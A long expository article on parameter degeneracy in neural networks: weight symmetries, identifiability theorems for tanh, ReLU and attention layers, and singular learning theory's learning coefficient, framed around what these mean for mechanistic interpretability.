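# Many weights, one function: parameter degeneracy and whether a neural network's mechanism is uniquely determined

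## Weights, functions and mechanisms: three questions about uniqueness

Parameter degeneracy means that many different settings of a neural network's weights compute the same function, or functions so close that the difference hardly matters. Mathematicians were already studying the simplest cases around 1990. The subject now also interests researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain how a trained network arrives at its outputs by examining its internal computations. Their explanations refer to particular neurons and weights. If other weights would have produced exactly the same behaviour, this raises the question of how much of an explanation describes the network and how much describes an arbitrary way of writing down its function.

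### From weights to a function

A neural network is a formula containing a great many adjustable numbers. Designers choose the shape of the formula, which is the network's architecture, and training sets the numbers, which are its weights. For a network with one hidden layer, Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks*, use a formula that for a single input and a single output reads

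f(x) = a₁σ(w₁x + b₁) + a₂σ(w₂x + b₂) + … + aₙσ(wₙx + bₙ),

with one term for each neuron. A neuron multiplies the input x by its input weight w, adds a bias b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ. The result is the neuron's activation. The network multiplies each activation by an output weight a and adds up the products. (The word "weights" usually covers the biases as well.) A popular choice for σ is ReLU, which returns its argument when that is positive and 0 otherwise.

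Large networks stack many such layers, and transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, add attention layers that move information between positions in a text. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that they call small, and it has 67 million weights.

A network's architecture and weights determine its function, since they give every input exactly one output. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call the map from weight settings to functions the "realization map". The function may not determine the weights, because several settings can compute the same function. Two weight settings of one architecture are functionally equivalent if they give the same output on every input, and all the settings that compute a given function form its equivalence class.

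### A network with two neurons

Take the function f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1). It is 0 for negative x, rises with slope 2 between 0 and 1, and rises with slope 1 after that. Two neurons suffice to compute it. If we write each neuron as a triple (input weight, bias, output weight), the formula corresponds to (1, 0, 2) and (1, −1, −1). Here are that setting and two others, with the arithmetic at x = 3:

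| Setting | First neuron | Second neuron | Activations at x = 3 | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0, 2) | (1, −1, −1) | 3 and 2 | 2·3 − 1·2 = 4 |
| Swapped | (1, −1, −1) | (1, 0, 2) | 2 and 3 | −1·2 + 2·3 = 4 |
| Rescaled | (2, 0, 1) | (0.5, −0.5, −2) | 6 and 1 | 1·6 − 2·1 = 4 |

The agreement holds for every x. Swapping the neurons only changes the order of a sum. Rescaling a neuron, by multiplying its input weight and bias by c and dividing its output weight by c, leaves its contribution unchanged because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. In the table, c is 2 for the first neuron and 0.5 for the second.

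Swapping and rescaling are weight-space symmetries, meaning transformations that leave the function unchanged whatever the weights are. A network's symmetries depend on its components. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that permuting neurons works for any activation function, while continuous rescaling fails for functions such as the sigmoid or tanh. A tanh neuron does allow its input and output weights to change sign together. Attention layers allow a larger set of transformations. An attention head weights positions using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix, and an invertible change of basis in one cancels against a matching change in the other. Reordering alone gives a hidden layer of ten neurons 3,628,800 arrangements that all compute the same function.

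The swap jumps from one point in weight space to another, whereas the rescaling can proceed gradually, through (1.1, 0, 1.82), (1.2, 0, 1.67) and so on, up to rounding, so the equivalent weights form a continuous curve. A degenerate direction is one in which the weights can move with little or no change in what the network computes. For example, moving in a straight line from (1, 0, 2) by adding 0.1 to the input weight and subtracting 0.2 from the output weight reduces the slope that this neuron contributes from 2 to 1.1 × 1.8 = 1.98. A step one tenth as long gives 1.9998, so the error shrinks with the square of the step. Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, provides ways to measure how much a trained network's weights can vary in this way.

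The discussion so far concerns agreement on every possible input. Training and testing use only some inputs, and agreement on those is a weaker condition. Suppose every x in the dataset lies between 0 and 1. The second neuron of the original setting is then inactive, and its output weight could be −1, 0 or 50 without changing the network's output on the data. At x = 3, though, an output weight of 0 gives 6 instead of 4. These settings are therefore equivalent on the data but not functionally equivalent. Zhao and colleagues also describe a looser relation, in which a change of weights preserves an average over the data distribution but may change individual outputs. A report that two networks "do the same thing" can therefore mean several things, and a direction that is degenerate on one dataset may not be degenerate on a wider one.

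### What it takes to be identifiable

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) informally defines it, the available observations suffice to recover it uniquely. Most useful identifiability claims require uniqueness only up to certain changes that everyone agrees are harmless. Such a claim is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the object to be recovered, the evidence, and the allowed changes. *An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (2021) specifies all three: the object is a network's weights, the evidence is the network's output on a specified set of inputs, and the allowed changes are scaling and permutation.

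The list of harmless changes may be incomplete. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a single neuron computing ReLU(ax + b) with no output weight. The settings (a, b) = (0, 0) and (0, −1) both give 0 for every x, yet no rescaling turns one into the other. So the familiar symmetries need not connect every member of an equivalence class. Whether they do depends on the architecture and has to be settled by theorems. Here, an equivalence class is the set of all weights that compute the same function. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead defines it as everything that symmetry transformations can reach from a given setting, which is a smaller set when the symmetries don't reach all the weights that compute the function.

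### What a description of a mechanism claims

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts behavioural interpretability, which treats the network as a black box and studies pairs of inputs and outputs, with mechanistic interpretability, which examines the activations and the parameters that produce them. A mechanism-level description specifies which internal parts compute which intermediate quantities, and how these produce the output. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) splits this into a "what", the algorithm, and a "where", its location in the network. In its example of a vision model that recognises rectangles, some modules find edges, others find right angles, and a final component checks that there are four right angles. For the two-neuron network, the description is that one neuron measures how far x is above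 0, the other measures how far x is above 1, and the output is twice the first value minus the second.

The field has no agreed formal definition of a mechanism, as *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) acknowledges. One difficulty is the level of detail. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, represent a network as a graph of variables, each computed from earlier ones, and treat an interpretation as a simplified graph that preserves the causal relations. At one extreme, a single node contains the whole network, and at the other, every neuron is a node. Both descriptions are correct, so asking for a unique one makes sense only after someone has chosen the level of detail. This kind of non-uniqueness is harmless because the descriptions don't contradict each other.

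### Three questions

Three questions about uniqueness are easy to run together:

- Does the function fix the weights?
- Do known weights fix the description of the mechanism?
- Does a decomposition method fix its own output?

For the two-neuron network, the function does not fix the weights, though it comes close. The graph of f bends at 0 and at 1, each bend needs a neuron of its own, and the flat stretch to the left of 0 rules out neurons that switch on as x falls. Swaps and rescalings are therefore all the freedom there is. Spare neurons bring freedom of another kind. Theiss and colleagues catalogue function-preserving changes that exist because ReLU(z) is the sum of a symmetric part, |z|/2, and a straight line, z/2. Using that fact, one can build a four-neuron network for the same function:

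f(x) = 2·ReLU(−x) − ReLU(1 − x) + ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(−x − 1).

At x = 3 only the third neuron is active, and its activation of 4 is the output. At x = −2 the other three are active, and their contributions of 4, −3 and −1 cancel to 0. The original network also outputs 0 at x = −2, but with both of its neurons inactive, so the two networks work differently. Even if we pad the original with two neurons of output weight 0 to match the architectures, swapping and rescaling neurons cannot turn one network into the other.

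Two networks can compute the same function with different weights without the workings of either being ambiguous. Anyone who has the weights of the four-neuron network can check that its neurons cancel at x = −2, and this remains true even though another network computes the same function without the cancellation. Similarly, two programs can sort a list by different procedures, and we can still tell from the source code of one which procedure it uses. The fact that the function does not fix the weights implies that known weights do not fix the mechanism only with a further premise, such as that a proper description must be the same for every member of the equivalence class. That premise needs its own defence. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) draws a related distinction between asking when a function determines the parameters behind it and asking what internal structure its realizations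 share.

Even when a network's weights are known, more than one description of its mechanism may fit, and this has nothing to do with equivalent weights. Méloux and colleagues trained a small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, to compute XOR (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1). Holding the network fixed, they enumerated its circuits, the subnetworks connecting inputs to outputs, and ran each one as if it were the whole network. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 535.8 ways to read the neurons as logic gates consistent with the activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that might implement them. This search found 159 mappings that passed their test of causal alignment perfectly, including some for each algorithm.

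Those are large numbers for such a small network. Some of the multiplicity comes from permissive criteria, since a circuit passes if it computes XOR on its own, whatever the rest of the network is doing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes the multiplicity to overdetermination, where several pathways are each sufficient for the behaviour, and distinguishes this from underspecification, which arises when input–output behaviour is the only evidence. Underspecification calls for stricter limits on admissible explanations, while overdetermination calls for more targeted interventions on the network.

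Whether a decomposition method determines a unique output is a question about the method rather than the network. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that a network's parameters form one long vector with no obvious division into parts. The two-neuron network is the vector (1, 0, 2, 1, −1, −1). Splitting it by neuron gives (1, 0, 2, 0, 0, 0) plus (0, 0, 0, 1, −1, −1), but any six numbers could be one part, with the remainder as the other. Parameter decomposition methods, including theirs, narrow the choice by searching for simple parts that sum to the original weights, with only a few necessary on any one input. The parts not needed on an input must also be removable in any combination.

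Such requirements might single out one division or allow many. The method also searches for an answer by numerical optimisation from a random start, so two runs might end in different places. Whether the runs agree does not settle whether the network has a definite mechanism. They could disagree because the method is unreliable, even if the mechanism is definite, or agree because the method has a strong built-in preference for one of several equally good answers. Bushnaq and colleagues note that one must first accept that "ground truth" mechanisms exist at all in networks beyond toy size.

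### Claims that survive a change of weights

Uniqueness matters in practice for claims such as "this neuron detects X". Barez and colleagues describe evidence that would support such a claim. For example, a neuron's activation is large at the word "blue" and near zero elsewhere, and changing the activation by hand pushes the model's output towards or away from things to do with blue. Reordering the neurons moves this one to a new position, where the claim still holds. Rescaling can double or halve its activations, so a statement like "it fires above 3" depends partly on an arbitrary unit, but the neuron still responds to the same words.

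A change of basis is a more serious problem for claims about individual coordinates. Inside an attention head, one can mix two coordinates of the query and key space, adjust the matrices to compensate, and get a head with identical outputs in which neither coordinate responds to "blue" alone. A claim about a single coordinate is therefore unjustified unless there is some further reason to prefer that basis. Sun and Toneva make the same point about circuits, where jointly changing the basis of a variable and the functions around it yields a new circuit that is just as faithful to the network.

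Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recommend looking for what stays the same across implementations, and revising the unit of explanation when a finding depends on one of them. They cite work on sparse autoencoders, tools that rewrite a network's activations as sums of a few learned directions. The individual directions may change between independent training runs while the subspaces they occupy recur. A claim about the subspace would then hold on a second run, even though a claim about one direction could fail.

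## Theorems on which weights compute the same function

It takes a line of algebra to check that a swap or a rescaling preserves a network's function. Proving that nothing else preserves it is much harder, because the proof has to rule out every other setting of the weights. Mathematicians have done this for tanh networks, ReLU networks and attention layers, but only under certain conditions. Networks that violate those conditions can have far more ways to change their weights without changing their function than swaps and rescalings provide.

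### Counting the exact symmetries

Apart from reordering, the symmetries of a neuron depend on an identity that its activation function satisfies. *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (Shen, 2023) sorts the common activation functions by that identity. For a neuron with input weight w, bias b and output weight a, the table shows the change that each identity permits. It also gives the number of equivalent settings of a layer of three neurons, assuming none is redundant.

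| Activation σ | Identity | Permitted change to (w, b, a) | Equivalent settings of three neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh | σ(−z) = −σ(z) | (−w, −b, −a) | 3!·2³ = 48 |
| sigmoid | σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z) | (−w, −b, −a), adding a to the output bias | 3!·2³ = 48 |
| ReLU, leaky ReLU | σ(cz) = cσ(z) for c > 0 | (cw, cb, a/c) | 3! = 6 families, each with 3 continuous dimensions |

Three tanh neurons can be ordered in 6 ways, and each has 2 choices of sign, so these symmetries give 6 × 2³ = 48 weight settings that compute the same function. In a deeper network, the counts for the hidden layers multiply. A single layer of 128 neurons has 128! ≈ 3.86 × 10²¹⁵ orderings. Shen removes this repetition in one-hidden-layer networks by listing the neurons in order of descending bias. This keeps one representative of each set of reorderings, and for 128 neurons the representatives fill 1/128! of the volume of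 weight space.

Rescalings form a continuum, so they are measured by the number of dimensions they take up. In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong show that rescaling removes one dimension for every hidden neuron of a fully connected ReLU network. The function of a network with S weights and H hidden neurons can therefore vary in at most S − H independent ways. The two-neuron network from the previous section has six weights and two rescalings, which leaves four numbers: the positions of its two kinks and the change of slope at each. In a deep network whose layers all have W neurons, rescaling accounts for about 1 dimension in W + 1, so the proportion falls as the network gets wider and is 0.1% at W = 1,000.

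If a block of layers adds its input to its output, the two share coordinates, so any symmetry that reorders or rescales one must do the same to the other. This matters for transformers, which have such residual connections throughout.

### Tanh networks

Sussmann proved in 1992 that permutations and sign flips are the only equivalences between tanh networks with one hidden layer, provided that the networks are irreducible. A network is reducible, in this sense, if it wastes a neuron in one of the following ways:

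- A neuron has output weight 0.
- A neuron has input weights that are all 0, so its activation is a constant that the output bias could supply.
- Two neurons have the same input weights and bias, up to a common sign, so one neuron could do the work of both.

For a network with a single input, a short argument shows where the theorem comes from. Let the input x be complex. This adds no information, because the function's values on the real line determine its values on the complex plane. Since tanh z is infinite at z = iπ/2 and at every further step of iπ up or down, the neuron a·tanh(wx + b) is infinite at a column of points in the plane. The column crosses the real line at −b/w, its points are π/|w| apart, and near each point p the neuron behaves like (a/w)/(x − p). The function therefore determines −b/w, |w| and a/w, and these determine w, b and a up to a common sign.

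Several neurons may share a column. The one with the largest |w| has the points nearest the real line, so we can identify it, subtract it from the function and repeat. The constant left after we subtract every neuron is the output bias. The argument fails exactly for reducible networks. A neuron with a = 0 or w = 0 produces no points where the function is infinite, and two neurons with the same w and b up to sign share all of their points, so we can recover only their combined strength.

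Reducibility requires exact equalities between weights, so a network with randomly drawn weights is irreducible with probability 1. Fefferman extended the result to deep tanh networks. Under a few conditions that almost all weights satisfy, two such networks that compute the same function have the same architecture and the same weights up to permutations and sign flips.

### ReLU networks with one hidden layer

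A ReLU neuron with one input puts a kink in the function at −b/w and changes the slope there by a|w|. Rescaling the neuron alters neither number. The kink does not reveal, however, whether the neuron is active to its left or to its right. Since ReLU(z) = ReLU(−z) + z, we can reverse a neuron and keep its kink, at the price of a leftover straight line with slope a·w. If we reverse several neurons whose slopes a·w add up to 0, the leftovers reduce to a constant, and the output bias can absorb it. For example,

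ReLU(−x) + ReLU(x − 1) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x) − 1.

Both sides fall to 0 at x = 0, stay flat until x = 1 and then rise. No permutation or rescaling turns one network into the other.

*An Embedding of ReLU Networks and an Analysis of their Identifiability* (Stock and Gribonval) shows that a one-hidden-layer ReLU network's outputs on some bounded set of inputs determine its weights, up to permutation and rescaling, if and only if the network is irreducible and has no twin neurons. Two neurons are twins if the input weights and bias of one are a multiple of those of the other, in which case their kinks coincide. A network is irreducible if no group of hidden neurons has products of output and input weights that sum to zero. Sussmann's irreducibility is a different condition.

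The two-neuron network meets the conditions because neither its slopes, 2 and −1, nor their sum is 0. The four-neuron network that computes the same function fails them in two ways. Its neurons ReLU(x + 1) and ReLU(−x − 1) are twins, and some groups of its slopes, −2, 1, 1 and 1, sum to 0. An even simpler example of failure is the function x ↦ x, which equals ReLU(x − t) − ReLU(t − x) + t for every t, so the two neurons' shared kink can be anywhere on the line without changing the function.

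Restricting inputs to a bounded set can change whether a function determines the weights. The neurons of |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) are twins, but Stock and Gribonval show that the function on the whole line still determines their weights. On the interval from −M to M, however, |x| also equals 2·ReLU(x) + ReLU(M − x) − M. This second network has a kink at x = M, so it differs from |x| only for inputs beyond M.

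### Deeper ReLU networks

With two inputs, the kinks of a ReLU network are lines in a plane, and in a deep network some of these lines bend. Bona-Pellissier, Bachoc and Malgouyres (2023), in *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network*, use an example with two hidden layers of two neurons each:

f(x, y) = ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(y) − 1) + ReLU(−ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(y) + 2).

The neurons of the lower hidden layer, ReLU(x) and ReLU(y), put kinks along the lines x = 0 and y = 0, which run straight across the whole plane. The upper layer's kinks lie where the arguments of the outer ReLUs change sign. For the left-hand term, the kink follows the vertical line x = 1 when y is negative and the slanted line x = y + 1 when y is positive, so it bends at y = 0. The other term's kink follows x = 2 and then x = 2y + 2, and also bends at y = 0. The locations of the kinks are therefore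 enough to identify which ones belong to the lower layer, because only those are straight.

The general proof follows the same idea. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues start by rescaling every neuron so that its input weights have length 1, which uses up the freedom to rescale. They then find the kinks that form complete straight lines (hyperplanes, when there are more than two inputs). These give the weights and biases of the lowest hidden layer. What remains is a network with one layer fewer, and the argument repeats. Their theorem concerns two networks with the same layer sizes that agree on a set of inputs. The networks differ only by permutations and positive rescalings if both meet these conditions:

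- No neuron's input weights are a linear combination of those of the other neurons in its layer. This forces each hidden layer to be no wider than the layer below it.
- Every neuron switches on or off somewhere in the interior of the region that the inputs reach.
- Wherever a neuron switches, the layers above pass the change on to the output.
- The kinks of the higher layers never line up into a complete hyperplane.

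Each condition blocks a specific way for two networks to agree. Without the condition on linear combinations, three neurons with two inputs and input weights (0, 2), (1, −1) and (−1, −1) can all reverse at once, because the weights sum to zero. Without the requirement that changes reach the output, a kink can stay out of sight: ReLU(ReLU(x + a) − 1 − a) equals ReLU(x − 1) for every positive a. The inner neuron switches at −a, but the outer neuron is off there and hides it. The condition on complete hyperplanes matters most when there is only one input. Then every kink is a point, so there are no corners to distinguish one layer's kinks from another's. For instance,

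−ReLU(1 − ReLU(x)) = ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) − 1.

Here the left network has its inner kink at 0 and its outer kink at 1, while the right network has them reversed.

Phuong and Lampert showed in 2020 that every ReLU architecture whose layers never widen has some choice of weights that is identifiable, and they gave sufficient conditions for weights to be identifiable. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues note that three of their own conditions are weaker than Phuong and Lampert's, while the one on complete hyperplanes is neither weaker nor stronger than its counterpart. Rolnick and Kording's 2020 result does not limit width, but it requires the kink of every neuron to cross the kinks of all neurons in neighbouring layers, and the function to be available on the whole input space. The example above fails the crossing requirement because the line x = 0 never meets the kink that starts along x = 1.

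These theorems have limits. The theorem by Bona-Pellissier and colleagues compares two networks that both satisfy its conditions, so it does not rule out an equivalent weight setting that violates them. It requires the networks to agree on a region of inputs with nonzero volume, so agreement on a finite dataset is not enough. It also covers only exact agreement, and nearly equal functions can have very different weights. Bona-Pellissier and colleagues cite a proof that, for any architecture with at least three neurons in the first hidden layer, there is a sequence of networks whose functions approach 0 everywhere while every weight setting that computes them grows without limit.

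Local results require less data. Stock and Gribonval consider a one-hidden-layer ReLU network without twins, where every hidden neuron has at least one nonzero input weight and one nonzero output weight. They prove that the network's outputs on a few well-chosen inputs rule out all other nearby weight settings except rescalings. At most (input dimension + 1) × (hidden neurons + 1) inputs are needed, which is six for the two-neuron network. They also describe a practical attack by Carlini and colleagues that recovers a remote model's weights up to floating-point precision by sending it chosen inputs and recording the outputs.

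### Redundant neurons and hidden symmetries

A neuron with output weight 0 contributes nothing, so its input weights and bias can take any values. Two neurons with identical input weights and biases can split their total output weight in any proportion without changing the function. Either kind of redundancy adds continuous families of weights to an equivalence class that would otherwise contain only isolated points or families of rescaled copies.

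The effect on tanh networks is dramatic. Suppose that a function needs only two tanh neurons, A and B, and that the network has three places for neurons, with the third one spare. We can then swap A and B by a continuous path along which the function never changes:

1. Move the input weights and bias of the spare neuron to those of A. This has no effect, because its output weight is 0.
2. Transfer A's output weight gradually to the third place, keeping the total constant. The first place is now spare.
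3. Move B to the first place in the same way, and then A to the second.

If we give the spare neuron the negative of A's input weights and bias, the transfer also flips A's sign. All reorderings and sign flips of the network therefore belong to one connected set. For a function that needs all three neurons, the 48 settings are isolated points, and any path between them passes through weights that compute other functions.

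In tanh networks, redundancy requires exact coincidences between weights, but in ReLU networks it can occur throughout whole regions of weight space. A neuron in the second hidden layer receives activations that are never negative. If its bias and all of its input weights are negative, it never switches on, and its output weight can take any value without changing the function. Small changes to the weights leave them negative, so the redundancy persists. If each sign were chosen at random with equal probability, this would happen to 1 neuron in 8 when the layer below has two neurons, and to fewer than 1 in 10³⁸ when it has 128. This kind of redundancy is therefore much more likely in networks with narrow layers, and each added layer adds neurons that can have it.

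Hidden symmetries are function-preserving changes of the weights that are neither permutations nor rescalings. One way to detect them is to compute the network's functional dimension, the number of independent directions in which a small change of the weights alters the function. Deng and colleagues credit Grigsby and colleagues with showing that this dimension never exceeds S − H and that it varies across weight space. They also report a 2026 result by Grillo and Montúfar that fully connected ReLU networks reach this bound somewhere in weight space if the input and every hidden layer have at least two neurons. Rescaling is the only way to vary the weights continuously without changing the function at points that reach the bound, but not at points of lower dimension.

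The exceptions are harder to list for deeper networks. With one hidden layer, rescaling is the only continuous freedom if the network has no twins and no neurons without a connection to the input or output. Stock and Gribonval construct a network with two hidden layers that has no twins but still has a continuous family of equivalent parameter settings that rescaling doesn't explain.

Hidden symmetries, however, hold only for some weights. Deng and colleagues consider rules that can change any weights of a given architecture and always preserve the network's function. They prove that the only such rules satisfying a strong smoothness condition are permutations combined with positive rescalings. The result covers fully connected, convolutional and residual networks with ReLU or leaky ReLU. The freedom to vary a dead neuron's weights, for example, cannot extend to such a rule, because it disappears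 as soon as the neuron becomes active.

### Attention heads

An attention head multiplies the vector xⱼ at each position j of the text by three matrices, W_Q, W_K and W_V, to obtain a query, a key and a value. Each of these has d numbers, where d is the dimension of the head. At position i the head compares its query with the keys, converts the scores into proportions αᵢⱼ that sum to 1 over j, and outputs

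Σⱼ αᵢⱼ W_O W_V xⱼ.

The matrices W_O and W_V enter only through their product. For any invertible d × d matrix C,

W_O W_V = W_O (C⁻¹C) W_V = (W_O C⁻¹)(C W_V),

so the head with output matrix W_O C⁻¹ and value matrix C W_V computes the same function. Suppose, for example, that the value has two coordinates v₁ and v₂, and W_O multiplies them by the vectors o₁ and o₂. We can store v₁ + v₂ in place of v₁ and use o₂ − o₁ in place of o₂. The output is then o₁(v₁ + v₂) + (o₂ − o₁)v₂ = o₁v₁ + o₂v₂, as before.

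The d² entries of the matrix C can all vary continuously, so 24 heads of dimension 128 have 24 × 128² = 393,216 directions in which the weights can change without changing the function. Each head has 128² = 16,384 of these directions. If the vectors xⱼ have 768 coordinates, that is one twelfth of the 2 × 768 × 128 = 196,608 weights in the head's W_V and W_O.

In this notation, the change of basis for queries and keys replaces W_K by D W_K and W_Q by (D⁻¹)ᵀ W_Q for any invertible D, which preserves every score xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ. Zhao and colleagues list this symmetry in their survey. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, allow only rotations and reflections because they multiply W_Q and W_K by the same matrix, which preserves every score only if that matrix preserves lengths and angles.

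A converse theorem for attention layers without position encoding first appeared in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers* (2024). *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates it as follows. Suppose two multi-head attention layers compute the same function, all of their matrices have full rank d, and no two heads within the same layer have the same product W_Qᵀ W_K. Then the layers have the same number of heads and differ only by a reordering of the heads and a choice of C and D for each head.

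The conditions hold for all but a negligible set of weights, and they play the same role as the condition that rules out twin neurons. Two heads with the same W_Qᵀ W_K attend to the same positions in the same proportions, so the layer's output depends on their products W_O W_V only through the sum. Any other two products of rank at most d with that sum give the same output.

### Position encodings and normalisation

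The way a transformer represents word order affects its symmetries. The original design added a fixed pattern of sines and cosines to the input vectors. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves the symmetries unchanged, because it only shifts the inputs. Rotary position encoding, which many current language models use, acts inside the attention head. It groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the position, so that the attention score depends on the distance between two words.

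The rotation sits between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so D cancels only if it commutes with every such rotation. D can therefore rotate and scale each coordinate pair but cannot mix pairs. Tran and colleagues describe the remaining freedom as one nonzero complex number per pair. They state that this freedom, head reordering and the free choice of C together make up the whole symmetry of a layer with rotary encoding. For 24 heads of dimension 128, the counts are as follows.

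| Matrices | Permitted change per head | Free directions per head | Free directions in 24 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_V and W_O | Any invertible C | 16,384 | 393,216 |
| W_Q and W_K, no encoding or sinusoidal encoding | Any invertible D | 16,384 | 393,216 |
| W_Q and W_K, rotary encoding | One angle and one scale per coordinate pair | 128 | 3,072 |

*GaugeQuant* (2026) and *Dead-Direction Conditioners* (2026) count half as many directions for the rotary case because they consider only rotations, not the stretching of keys against queries. *GaugeQuant* treats this symmetry as too small to be useful and instead rotates the value space, choosing a basis in which the weights are easier to store at low precision. It also notes that in many models several query heads share one set of keys and values, and so must share one C. If the 24 heads shared values in groups of four, the free directions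 for W_V and W_O would drop from 393,216 to 98,304.

*Dead-Direction Conditioners* tests whether the distinction matters in training, using an optimiser that accounts for the symmetry directions. On a small task, a version built for rotary attention's actual symmetry reached a final accuracy of 0.977, against 0.955 for one that assumed arbitrary rotations, with half the variance between random seeds. This is a modest gain on one toy problem, but it suggests that the smaller symmetry group is the right one.

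The layers of a transformer communicate through the residual stream, a vector for each position that every layer reads and then adds to. Layers read and write with matrices, so without normalisation these matrices could absorb any change of basis for the whole stream, leaving the function unchanged. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its coordinates before each layer reads it. *ARO* (2026) notes that this operation commutes with every rotation of the stream, since rotations preserve length. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean of the coordinates, which confines the vectors to a sphere within the hyperplane perpendicular to (1, 1, …, 1), as *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) explains. The rotations that commute with LayerNorm must therefore preserve that direction.

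After dividing, normalisation layers usually multiply each coordinate by a learned gain. A rotation mixes coordinates that the gains stretch by different amounts, so applying one rotation to every matrix no longer preserves the function. According to *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026), RMSNorm leaves only reorderings and sign flips of the stream's coordinates, and LayerNorm leaves only reorderings. *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models* (Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar result for a complete language model. It lists one reordering of the stream that all layers share, the free choices of C and D in each head (for a model without rotary encoding), and reorderings of the heads and of the neurons between attention layers. It also includes a reordering of the vocabulary, which gives the same function only after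 relabelling the words.

Wolanowsky and colleagues add that their list is incomplete, and one omission is important here. We can multiply the gains by any nonzero factors and divide the following matrix by the same factors, coordinate by coordinate, without changing the function. This lets us set every gain to 1, so that the gains no longer prevent rotations. A model with RMSNorm therefore has equivalent settings for every rotation of its residual stream, which for 768 coordinates adds 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 free directions. The argument requires that no gain is 0 and that the model keeps separate matrices for turning words into vectors and vectors back into words. If those two matrices share their weights, we can't absorb the last normalisation layer's gains into the output matrix without also changing the input matrix. The rotations are then again restricted to reorderings and sign flips,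 except among coordinates whose gains are equal.

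## Degenerate directions around a trained network: singular learning theory

The theorems on exact equivalence don't cover weight settings that compute almost the same function, and they don't measure how much the trained weights can change without raising the loss much. Singular learning theory, founded by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, provides such a measure. Watanabe takes the set of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum and calculates how fast its volume shrinks as ε goes to zero. The volume shrinks more slowly when the weights have more freedom to vary.

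### The volume of nearly optimal weights

Let L(w) be the loss of a network with weights w, averaged over the true distribution of the data, and let K(w) = L(w) − L(w₀), where w₀ is a setting of the weights that minimises L. In the survey *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework between Statistical Mechanics*, Watanabe (2024) studies the set of weights with K(w) ≤ ε, whose volume we can call V(ε).

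With a single weight and K = w², the set is the interval from −√ε to √ε, so V(ε) = 2√ε. With two weights and K = a² + b², the set is a disc of radius √ε, so V(ε) = πε. Each weight that the loss constrains quadratically contributes a factor of √ε to the volume.

Now suppose that N_free of the N weights have no effect on the loss, and that the other k = N − N_free contribute c₁w₁² + c₂w₂² + … + c_kw_k². Each of these k weights can move a distance of at most √(ε/cᵢ), so together they fill an ellipsoid with volume proportional to

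ε^(k/2) / √(c₁c₂…c_k).

The free weights multiply this by a constant, the size of the region in which we let them move. The steepness of the loss, given by the numbers cᵢ, also affects only the constant. The exponent is half the number of constrained weights.

Watanabe proved that a similar law holds for much more complicated loss functions, provided that they are real-analytic (equal to their own power series near every point). As ε goes to zero,

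V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (log 1/ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient, which is always a positive rational number. The whole number m is its multiplicity, which usually matters less because a power of ε outweighs a power of a logarithm. In the case with free weights above, λ = (N − N_free)/2. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023), λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to specify the weights well enough to halve an already small error.

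The two-neuron network from the opening section has six weights and two rescalings. If the inputs cover both of its kinks and the loss is the mean squared difference from the network's own function, the loss grows quadratically in the other four dimensions, so λ = (6 − 2)/2 = 2. If every input lies between 0.2 and 0.8, the second neuron is always off and its three weights are free. The first neuron only has to match the slope and intercept of a straight line, which leaves one degree of freedom among its three weights, so λ = (6 − 4)/2 = 1. The learning coefficient therefore depends on the data distribution as well as on the network.

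Watanabe calls a learning problem regular if a single weight setting minimises the loss and the loss curves upward in every direction from it, and singular otherwise. For a regular problem, λ = N/2. The rescalings and changes of basis in the previous section are enough to make neural networks with hidden layers singular.

### Where counting flat directions goes wrong

Researchers normally find the flat directions at a minimum by computing the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. If the loss near the minimum is quadratic in some weights and doesn't depend on the rest, the learning coefficient λ is half the rank of the Hessian. But this shortcut can fail even for very small networks.

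Take the network f(x) = a·b·x, which multiplies its input by two weights. Suppose the correct output is always 0 and x² averages 1. The loss is then L = a²b². Its second derivatives are 2b², 2a² and 4ab, which are all 0 at the origin. Judging by the Hessian alone, both weights are free there and λ would be 0.

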